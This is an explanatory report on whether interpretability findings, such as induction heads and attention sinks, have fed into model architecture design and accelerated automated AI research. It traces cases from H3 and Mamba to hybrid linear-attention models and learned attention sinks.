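# Does progress in interpretability accelerate automated AI research and recursive self-improvement?

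## What interpretability and automated AI research are

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Automated AI research is AI research done by AI systems, which propose experiments, run them and judge the results. The two fields developed separately. People were studying what neural networks learn long before modern deep learning, and many who work on interpretability today hope to make AI safer. Automated AI research came largely out of the coding tools that AI companies first gave their own engineers.

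Interpretability is connected to automated AI research because an explanation of how a model works may also help researchers build a stronger or cheaper one. AI agents now do a growing share of model building, so an insight that improves the models could also improve the agents and speed up further research. Whether this happens in practice, and how much, bears on what interpretability researchers should publish.

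One reason to doubt that interpretability accelerates AI research is that AI got most of the way to its present state without developers understanding the mechanisms inside their models. Developers design a training process, which produces the capabilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that they don't need to understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do. Yet the same review lists "improved network design" among the field's goals, so at least some people in the field expect understanding to help with engineering.

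### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer predicts what comes next in a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically dozens. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so each position in the text carries a running total through the stack. After the final layer, the model converts the total at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

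A layer has two parts. One is a set of attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. For the current position a head computes a vector called a query, *q*. For each position it can draw on, it computes a key, *k*, and a value, *v*. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets:

weight on position *j* = exp(*q*·*kⱼ*/√*d*) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all positions

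Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The weights add up to one, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values. Because each token is compared with every token before it, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Much of the engineering described in later sections aims to avoid this computation.

The other part of the layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a large matrix, sets negative results to zero or close to it, and multiplies the output by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are called neurons.

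A model uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the entries of the matrices. Training adjusts billions of them at a time, and afterwards they stay fixed. (The attention weights in the formula are not weights in this sense, because the model computes them afresh for each text.) Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input, so they change with every sentence. A researcher who has the model's files can read and overwrite all the weights and activations, which no neuroscientist can do with the equivalent parts of a brain.

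### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can see every number inside a model without understanding what the numbers mean. The natural approach is to look at neurons one by one, which sometimes works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected an older type of language network by hand and found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads do too.

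The usual explanation is that a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as directions in the space of activations, each spread over many neurons. A direction or pattern that corresponds to a recognisable concept is called a feature. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for vastly more directions than dimensions if the directions only have to be almost at right angles to one another. The small overlaps do little harm as long as only a few features are active at a time.

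A sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering those directions. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activations of the model under study. It takes an activation vector *x*, turns it into a much longer list *f*, and tries to rebuild *x* from the list:

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), *x̂* = *Vf* + *c*

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* are the weights to learn. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …). The squared term penalises reconstruction error, and the λ term penalises every nonzero entry in the list. For any given input, the result is a short list of active features from a very large dictionary. A researcher then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and names it, for example "legal language" or "the Golden Gate Bridge".

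By mid-2024 this method worked on models with billions of weights. Barez and colleagues catalogue its known faults. Some dictionary entries never activate, and training the same autoencoder from a different random starting point yields a different dictionary. The dictionary is therefore a useful description of the activations, but not a reliable list of the model's components.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a standard example, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that one name has occurred twice, others pass that information on, and a last group, the name movers, copies the other name to the output.

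Researchers can test such an explanation by removing a component and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over many other sentences, so that it carried no information about this one, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrank. When they did this to the name movers, the preference hardly changed, because other heads that had contributed little until then took over the copying. A removal test can therefore badly understate what a component does in the intact model. The remedy is to test the circuit on its own as well, by removing everything else and seeing whether the behaviour remains.

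### Three kinds of work under one name

Wang and colleagues used reverse engineering, the core of mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues break it into decomposing the network, describing what the pieces do, and validating the descriptions. It can reveal mechanisms that researchers did not expect. A small transformer trained to do clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation, using what amounts to a Fourier transform. Researchers understood this method only after the network had learned it. Reverse engineering gives the most detailed account of a mechanism, and in principle the most to work with for someone designing a new one, but it is slow.

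Probing and steering start instead with a concept the researcher already has in mind, and neither requires knowing the circuit. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from the model's activations. For a yes-or-no property such as "this sentence is in the past tense", it might compute a weighted sum of the activations and convert that into a probability. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests this more directly. The researcher adds a multiple of some vector to the activations while the model is running and checks whether the behaviour changes.

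Engineers also study model internals informally, though they seldom call it interpretability. When a training run keeps failing, an engineer might plot the size of the activations layer by layer, or look at where the attention heads put their weight, and notice something odd. That clue may lead to a fix even without a theory of the mechanism. People who design models do this as part of their job, so a finding can lead to a change in the next model within days.

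The answer to this report's question depends partly on how broadly interpretability is defined. If any examination of a model's internals counts, the field gets credit for many engineering improvements, but it gets much less credit if only reverse-engineered circuits count. The cases in the following sections span this range, so the kind of work behind each finding matters.

### Automated AI research and recursive self-improvement

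In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defined AI R&D automation in its *Technical primer* as the growing delegation of research work to AI systems. These systems write and run code, repair research infrastructure, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas. This could create a feedback loop, since more capable AI can do more research and the research can produce more capable AI. AISI uses the term recursive self-improvement only for full automation of that process, with no human intervention needed. It considers the speed and extent of the trend uncertain and sees reasons why progress could slow down or speed up.

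Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI systems can build better AI systems, which then do the same work better, even while people still make many of the decisions. AISI's full version is the extreme case.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", its term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. AISI's directors wrote to the British prime minister at the end of November, and a German blog post summarising the letter, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), puts OpenAI's ratio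 at almost six.

Agent hours measure an input to research, though, and OpenAI acknowledges that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning makes up a very small fraction of what the agents write. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Researchers are running more experiments than ever, but they also have much more computing power than in 2025, so the increase can't all be attributed to the agents. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

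Anthropic instead measures the share of the work that its model Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes this share as one of three public metrics, alongside oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. The share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Huamani (2026) explained in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, an Associated Press story, that Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. In about 90% of the work, Claude at least does large chunks under close direction. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

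The Chinese technology site IT之家 explained in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) how Anthropic arrived at the 26%. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation on a six-step scale from the research group Epoch AI, so Claude models were assessing Claude's own work. Anthropic also concedes that the line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective, as 吕 (2026) reported in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*. The grading alone probably doesn't explain a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, but the 26% itself could easily be some way off.

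In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), AI agents show the clearest gains on problems where someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another project, Claude agents worked on how to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap left by weak supervision, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

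Models are still weakest at choosing what to work on, but they have improved. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour and asked various models to suggest a next step. A Claude judge that was told how each session had ended preferred the suggestion of the best November 2025 model to the human's in 51% of cases, and that of the best April 2026 model in 64%. The comparison is unfair to the researchers because Anthropic picked moments at which they had gone wrong, but the trend is still informative.

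*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, estimates how much faster the models themselves are improving, which none of these figures measures. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR's estimate is about twice the earlier pace.

### From a finding to a better researcher

Interpretability could accelerate automated AI research through a feedback loop. A researcher learns something about a model's internals and uses it to design a better model, or an equally good one that needs less compute to run. The better model makes a better research agent, and the more efficient one lets a laboratory run more agents on the same chips. The agents then produce more findings, some of which will concern model internals, since AI agents already do interpretability work.

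The link between better models and better agents is hard to dispute. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. If there is a weak link, it is near the start, between the interpretability finding and the design change.

A closed loop need not produce growth without limit, either. If each improvement leads to a further improvement half its size, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, or twice the original gain. Growth would be unlimited only if each improvement led to another at least as large. A single finding that leads to a better model is therefore evidence for one link in the loop, but little evidence of how strong the loop is.

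Authors like to explain after the fact why a successful design works, and it is easy to write an explanation that follows this chain. Three tests help to sort these explanations.

*Did the finding about the model's internals come first, and did it guide the design?* Many explanations come after the design has succeeded, and these may be correct without having contributed to it. The dates of the finding and the design help establish whether it did, as do the designers' own accounts of what they tried and why.

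*Did leading models adopt the result?* Many ideas improve a small model in a paper and then go unused. Anyone can check the architecture of a model with public weights, but companies deliberately keep most of the evidence about closed models private. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A lack of public evidence that a closed model uses a technique is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't.

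*Would it have come soon anyway?* This question is the hardest to answer because we can't observe what would have happened without interpretability. The best evidence that the gain would have come anyway is usually that another group reached the same design by trial and error at around the same time. In that case, interpretability made the gain come sooner, but the gain was possible without it.

An example from image recognition illustrates the tests. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to visualise what the filters responded to in AlexNet, the network that had won the main image-recognition contest the year before. They saw that its first layer picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and that its second layer showed artefacts from sampling the image too sparsely. So they shrank the first layer's filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and halved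 the spacing between samples, which cut the error rate by more than a percentage point.

Here the finding came first and showed the designers what to change. Leading networks moved to smaller filters, and VGG, one of the strongest networks of 2014, used only 3 by 3 filters. But its designers chose that size by building deeper networks and measuring their accuracy, without needing pictures of the filters. The visualisations probably brought this gain forward by a year or so at most.

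## From induction heads to alternatives to attention

The best-known case of interpretability influencing model design starts with a small circuit that copies text. Researchers at Anthropic described it in December 2021, in two-layer, attention-only toy transformers, and named its main component the induction head. A year later, a group based mostly at Stanford used the finding to design a substitute for attention that needs less compute. Some people in AI safety took this as the first real sign that their field's research was making AI more capable.

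### How an induction head works

If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, and A appears again, B is a good guess for the next token. For instance, if a novel has already mentioned the Dursleys and the text now reads "The Durs", the next token is probably "leys".

Two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction. The first head copies information from each token to the token after it, so the vector at B's position records that the previous token was A. When the model reaches the later A, the second head, called the induction head, computes a query that matches any position preceded by an A. The key at B's position matches because it contains the information the first head copied there. The induction head therefore puts most of its attention weight on B, copies B's identity to the current position and raises the probability of B as the next token.

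A one-layer transformer can't do this because the key at B's position has to depend on the token before B, and only an earlier layer can supply that information. The circuit works even on random tokens that never occurred together in training, so it isn't a stored list of common word pairs. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this property to find induction heads in larger models. They gave each model a random sequence followed by a copy of it, and checked which heads attended to the right earlier token and made the model more likely to predict it.

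Their main and much bolder proposal was that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token) at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In transformers with at least two layers, the difference jumped early in training from under 0.15 to about 0.4, which means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same short period. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

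The timing could have had a common cause. Perhaps the models had just learned to pass information between layers, which would help many circuits at once. So Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction easy. They replaced each key with a mixture of itself and the key before it:

new key at *j* = *s*·*kⱼ* + (1 − *s*)·*kⱼ₋₁*

Training sets *s*, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. This "smeared key" gives an induction head information about the previous token without a first head. One-layer models with smeared keys did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than without them.

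Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models destroyed almost all of their in-context learning, but for the largest models the 2022 evidence was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the removal experiments to models with up to 3 billion parameters (trainable weights). Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters could only guess at artificial sequences that they could otherwise predict from context, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Induction heads clearly matter, but how much of everyday in-context learning they explain is still uncertain, because artificial repeating sequences suit them.

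### From the circuit to the H3 layer

A state space model avoids attention's costly token-by-token comparisons by reading the text in order and keeping a summary of fixed size, the state:

*xᵢ* = *A xᵢ₋₁* + *B uᵢ*, *yᵢ* = *C xᵢ*

Here *uᵢ* is the input at position *i*, *xᵢ* is the state, *yᵢ* is the output, and training sets the matrices *A*, *B* and *C*. When the model generates text, each new token takes the same amount of computation however much text came before. In 2022 these models did well on audio and time series but trailed transformers on language. Nobody knew whether the models lacked some ability or had just received less tuning.

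In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used Olsson and colleagues' account of induction heads and in-context learning as a guide to what a language model has to be able to do, and built two small tests from it. In the induction task, the model reads about 30 tokens in which a special marker appears twice, the second time at the end, and has to output the token that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then a key such as "a", and has to answer "2".

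Two existing state space layers, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did poorly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these layers lacked two abilities: remembering a token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. The table gives the accuracy of two-layer models on the tests and the perplexity of 12-layer models on web text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

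| Layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% | – | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

An H3 layer computes queries, keys and values, as attention does, and combines them like this:

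output = *Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and the two SSMs are small state space models. Given the sequence "a 3 … a", one part of the layer could set *K* to 1 when the current token is "a" and 0 otherwise. The shift SSM delays this signal by one step, so it is 1 at the token "3". Multiplying by *V* lets the "3" through and blocks every token that doesn't follow an "a". The diagonal SSM stores the "3" and keeps repeating it. When "a" appears again, *Q* becomes 1 and the layer outputs the stored "3".

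The shift SSM does the job of the first head in the induction circuit. Fu and colleagues also sketch how two attention layers would solve the task, following the construction by Olsson and colleagues, and point out that the first layer approximates a shift matrix.

On real text, H3 removed nearly 90% of the perplexity gap between Gated State Spaces and attention. But when the models included two attention layers (last column of the table), Gated State Spaces came within 0.2 perplexity of H3, although it had failed the induction task almost completely. Once a model has a little attention, a low-compute layer that can recall things by itself helps much less. The tests also don't perfectly predict how layers rank on text, since S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both tests but did worse on text.

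Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids of H3 and attention with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a standard text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. Training H3 quickly required a new algorithm for running it on graphics chips, and that algorithm did not draw on research into induction heads.

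For a text of *n* tokens, the computation in attention grows with *n*², and in H3 with *n* log *n*. For 1,000 tokens, that is 1,000,000 steps against about 10,000, a factor of 100. For a million tokens, the factor is about 50,000. These figures leave out constant factors and the rest of the model, where computation grows in proportion to *n* in both cases, so the real reduction is smaller, especially on short texts. In a hybrid, the computation in the remaining attention layers also still grows with *n*².

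### Harder tests and better layers

Some of the same researchers followed H3 with Hyena in early 2023. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) describes its design tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". The researchers made the recall and induction tests harder by enlarging the vocabulary, and used the results to choose among designs. Hyena generalises H3's alternation of memory and multiplication to any number of rounds. At 335 million parameters, it matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training compute and no attention layers. A Hyena layer ran 100 times as fast as highly optimised attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens, but only twice as fast at 8,000.

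Hyena and H3 were weaker than their test scores suggested. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models on the same data and found that these layers trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. On average, 82% of the gap came from the 6.4% of tokens that complete a word pair which appeared earlier in the passage and was rare in training. On those tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

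The earlier tests were too easy because each sequence contained only one question, always at the same place, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires many lookups at varying distances among thousands of possible tokens. Arora and colleagues built a test with these properties, called multi-query associative recall. They proved that layers like H3 and Hyena need to be wider to solve it for longer sequences, while attention layers don't. They then let a few layers look up repeated pairs directly, and the best of these hybrids closed 97.4% of the gap with attention.

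They sorted prediction errors by kind of token, which doesn't require looking at the model's internals. Induction heads were part of the reason people considered recall important, but the more useful diagnosis came from ordinary error analysis.

Gu and Dao (2023) published *Mamba* in the same month. They traced the weakness of earlier state space models to keeping *A*, *B* and *C* the same at every step, which prevents a model from storing or ignoring a token based on its content. They illustrated this with the induction task and with selective copying, in which the tokens to remember come at irregular intervals. In Mamba, the current token determines *B*, *C* and how strongly the state updates. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the induction task on sequences of a million tokens. In language modeling, a 3-billion-parameter Mamba model matched transformers twice its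 size. Gu and Dao also relate their mechanism to the gates that recurrent networks had used since the 1990s to control what to remember, so induction heads were only one of its sources.

A fixed-size state still limits recall. Mamba recognises repeated patterns but needs longer contexts than a transformer before it can continue them, according to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026). Designers still use the induction task. *Geometric SSM* (2025) and *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) both use harder versions in which the cue is a series of tokens, and researchers now also rank candidate architectures automatically with such tasks.

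### Hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

Most of the cheap layers in the newest large models belong to a related family, linear attention. Such a layer stores key-value pairs in a single matrix *S*:

write: *S* ← *S* + *v kᵀ*, read: *y* = *S q*

If all keys have length one and are at right angles to one another, a query equal to an earlier key returns exactly the value stored with it. But a space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 such keys. After that they overlap, and each read returns a mixture of several values. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) treats this interference as the main failure that newer designs try to fix. One remedy is the delta rule:

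*S* ← *S* + β(*v* − *S k*)*kᵀ*

The layer reads what the matrix already returns for the key, then writes only the correction. If β is 1 and the key has length one, reading the same key immediately afterwards returns exactly *v*.

The Chinese company Moonshot built its Kimi Delta Attention on this rule and added finer control over what the memory forgets. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 48-billion-parameter model that uses Kimi Delta Attention in three of every four attention layers, and compared it with an ordinary-attention model trained with the same recipe. The hybrid did better on every task they evaluated and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. It also needed up to 75% less memory for earlier tokens, as expected when only one attention layer in four still stores a key and a value for each token. According to codepointer's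 *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the memory that replaces these keys and values is one 128-by-128 matrix of numbers per head. An ordinary head whose keys and values have 128 entries each would fill that much space after 64 tokens.

Moonshot then scaled the design up almost 60-fold. Kimi K3, whose weights it released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the leading open model of the time. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps all 69 and also reduces the computation in the other 24 by letting each token attend to at most 2,048 selected positions.

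Other developers have made similar choices. 李 (2026) reported in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* that 34 of the 45 layers in GLM-5.3-Flash use Moonshot's design. Raschka (2025) lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Next as a hybrid of the same family, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine attention with a successor to Mamba. But MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used linear attention in most layers of its M1 model and then returned to full attention for M2 in late 2025, because its hybrids had done worse at multi-step reasoning as they got larger.

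The developers give interpretability little credit. Zhang and colleagues' summary of the design emphasises the finer forgetting and an efficient algorithm, and mentions neither induction heads nor recall. In the K3 announcement, Kimi (2026) describes the design as a way to improve how information flows along the sequence. But the Kimi Linear team did use multi-query recall as one of its small tests of the new layer. And in 2024 Songlin Yang, later a member of that team, worked out with other colleagues how to train delta-rule layers efficiently. They justified the work partly by those layers' better associative recall.

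### How much of this is due to interpretability

The discovery of induction heads guided the design of H3. The induction-head paper came out nine months earlier, Fu and colleagues acknowledge it, and H3's shift step reproduces part of the circuit. But they took the general form of the layer from linear attention and the associative recall task from a 2016 paper on neural memory. Interpretability contributed less to Mamba, where the induction task was one motivation among several. It influenced Kimi Delta Attention indirectly, through the habit of testing new layers on recall.

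No leading language model uses H3 or Hyena as published, although Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, uses Hyena's successors. Mamba's descendants and delta-rule layers are now in some of the strongest open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed whether their closed models contain such layers.

H3's shift step has spread further than the rest of its design. It is now used in the form of a short convolution, a filter that mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. Mamba and Kimi Delta Attention both include one, as does Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. Two of the four short convolutions in each Inkling layer act directly on the keys and values, so they look a lot like smeared keys. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* explains them, without reference to induction,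 as a way to handle local context and free the attention heads for other work. Raschka notes that the developers published no experiment isolating their effect, so people outside the company can't tell how much they help.

These architectures would very probably have come soon even without interpretability. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the delta rule to linear attention in February 2021, ten months before Anthropic described induction heads. In September 2021 David So and colleagues at Google reported that an automated search had found that short convolutions on queries, keys and values improve transformers. The Gated State Spaces hybrid in the table had already mixed a few attention layers into a state space model before H3 appeared. The main components of today's hybrids thus came from outside interpretability. Induction heads gave designers a good reason to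 concentrate on recall and a test that runs in minutes on a tiny model. This may have saved the field some months, but it is hard to argue that it saved much more.

### Did any such advance last?

In 2023 a forum post presented H3 as the first real-world example of interpretability research feeding into capabilities. The H3 paper had already helped prompt a debate about whether to publish interpretability research. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, replied that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Authors had credited interpretability for advances before, he wrote, but as far as he knew none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted as models got larger. He cited the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat structure built in by hand. Chan conceded that a single lasting advance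 could have a very large effect.

He was right about H3 itself, which had no future as a language model. His broader claim was reasonable in 2023 but no longer holds as he put it. Mamba's designers cite the induction task as part of their motivation, and Nvidia uses Mamba's descendants in large production models. Layers that their designers tested on recall make up three quarters of the attention layers in a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. He would still be right to say, more narrowly, that no leading model is publicly known to use a component that its designers could have found only through interpretability.

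## Attention sinks and changes to production models

Research on attention sinks led to changes in the attention mechanism that several large open-weight models now use. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives much of a head's attention although its content matters little. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and similar models, the first token can be the most attended token in 98% of heads.

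### Why sinks form

Because attention weights always sum to one, a head can't output nothing when no token is relevant. Suppose a head normally attends to the subject of a verb, and none of the five tokens so far is a subject. If all five match scores are 0, each token gets a weight of 0.2, and the head adds the average of five irrelevant values to the running total. Lowering every score to −10 would leave the weights unchanged, because softmax, the formula for the weights, depends only on the differences between scores.

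Training finds a way around this by giving the first token a fairly high score almost everywhere, say 5:

| Score of first token | Scores of the other four | Weight on first token | Weight on the other four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If the first token's value vector is close to zero, so is the head's output in the second row, and the head is effectively switched off. In the third row, a relevant token appears with a score of 8 and easily outweighs the sink.

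*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this switch as an implicit gate. The total weight on the other tokens is σ(*L* − *s₁*), where *s₁* is the first token's score and *L* is the logarithm of the sum of exp(score) over the others. The sigmoid function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In the table's second row, *L* is ln 4, or about 1.4, so the weight is σ(1.4 − 5), or about 0.03.

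Federico Barbero and colleagues explain sinks differently. They argue that the many layers of a deep transformer would mix information between tokens until the tokens' vectors all became alike, and that sinks prevent this by limiting the mixing. The two explanations are compatible, since a head that is switched off doesn't mix anything.

### StreamingLLM

A chatbot stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store grows with the conversation. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory but makes the model much worse at predicting text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. The model's perplexity was 5,158 when the store held only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

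Attention maps suggested why. Above the bottom two layers, the heads put most of their weight on the first few tokens. Deleting those tokens therefore removes most of the sum in the softmax denominator and inflates all the other weights. To check whether the content of the first tokens mattered, Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original words. They argue that the first tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them.

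The resulting method, StreamingLLM, keeps four initial tokens and a sliding window of recent ones. It needs no retraining and remained stable over 4 million tokens. It ran up to 22 times as fast as recomputing the window for every new token, the only alternative that gave acceptable quality. Xiao and colleagues list Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Hugging Face's Transformers among the software that adopted it. The method reduces the computation needed for long sessions, but the model still can't use anything that has left the window. It would also have arrived without this group, because Chi Han and colleagues had published a similar method about a month earlier.

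Xiao and colleagues then trained small models (160 million parameters) with a special learned token at the start of every text. These models needed only that one token as a sink and did about as well as ordinary models on standard tests. They recommended training all future models this way.

### Massive activations

StreamingLLM did not explain how a model makes an arbitrary first token attract so many queries. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, traced the attraction to a few very large activations. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, a middle layer outputs about 40,000 activations with a median size of 0.2. At most four of them are massive, and the largest is around 2,600. These massive activations always occur in the same two entries of the vector, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly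 in layer 2 and barely change until layer 30.

Each layer rescales its input vectors before it computes keys and values. At tokens with massive activations, a few entries are so much larger than the rest that the rescaled vector is nearly the same whatever the word was. This lets a head learn a key that most queries attend to and a value that hardly varies.

Sun and colleagues tested this account by changing the four activations. Setting them to zero made the model's perplexity infinite and cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average over 100 other texts had almost no effect. The activations therefore carry no information about the text, and the model uses them as constants that its architecture doesn't provide. When Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each head, the massive activations never formed, and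 the model performed just as well.

Later work found a weaker link between massive activations and attention sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that some changes to the rescaling step suppress massive activations but leave the sinks intact. Engineers have a separate reason to remove massive activations, because such outliers make low-precision arithmetic harder. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that those in Google's Gemma 3 exceed the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold.

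### The learned sink in gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in which every head has an artificial sink:

weight on position *j* = exp(*sⱼ*) ÷ (exp(*b*) + the sum of exp(*s*) over all positions)

Here *sⱼ* is the score of position *j*, and each head has its own learned *b*. If five tokens all score 0 and *b* is 5, their weights add up to 0.03. The other 0.97 goes to *b*, which has no value vector and so adds nothing to the head's output.

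OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the term to attention sinks and "off-by-one attention", and explains that it lets a head attend to no tokens. Evan Miller proposed off-by-one attention in a blog post in July 2023, two months before StreamingLLM. He suggested adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which is the same as fixing *b* at 0.

OpenAI published no comparison of its models with and without the term, but the Chinese company Xiaomi published one for a model of its own. In Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, most layers let a token attend only to the latest 128 tokens, which cuts the memory for keys and values almost sixfold. Later in a text, heads in these layers can't attend to the first token, their usual sink. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes tests on a model with 32 billion parameters. It scored 57.3 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge,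 with full attention everywhere, 54.9 with the short windows, and 58.3 with the short windows and a learned sink. The sink made no difference on school mathematics problems. Xiaomi adopted it for the full 309-billion-parameter model, while acknowledging that the theory of sinks was still unsettled.

The gain doesn't carry over to every design. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that MiniMax tried the same term and saw no consistent improvement. In several heads the first token kept acting as the sink, so MiniMax left the term out. The heads in its model could still attend to the first token, which may be why an artificial sink added so little.

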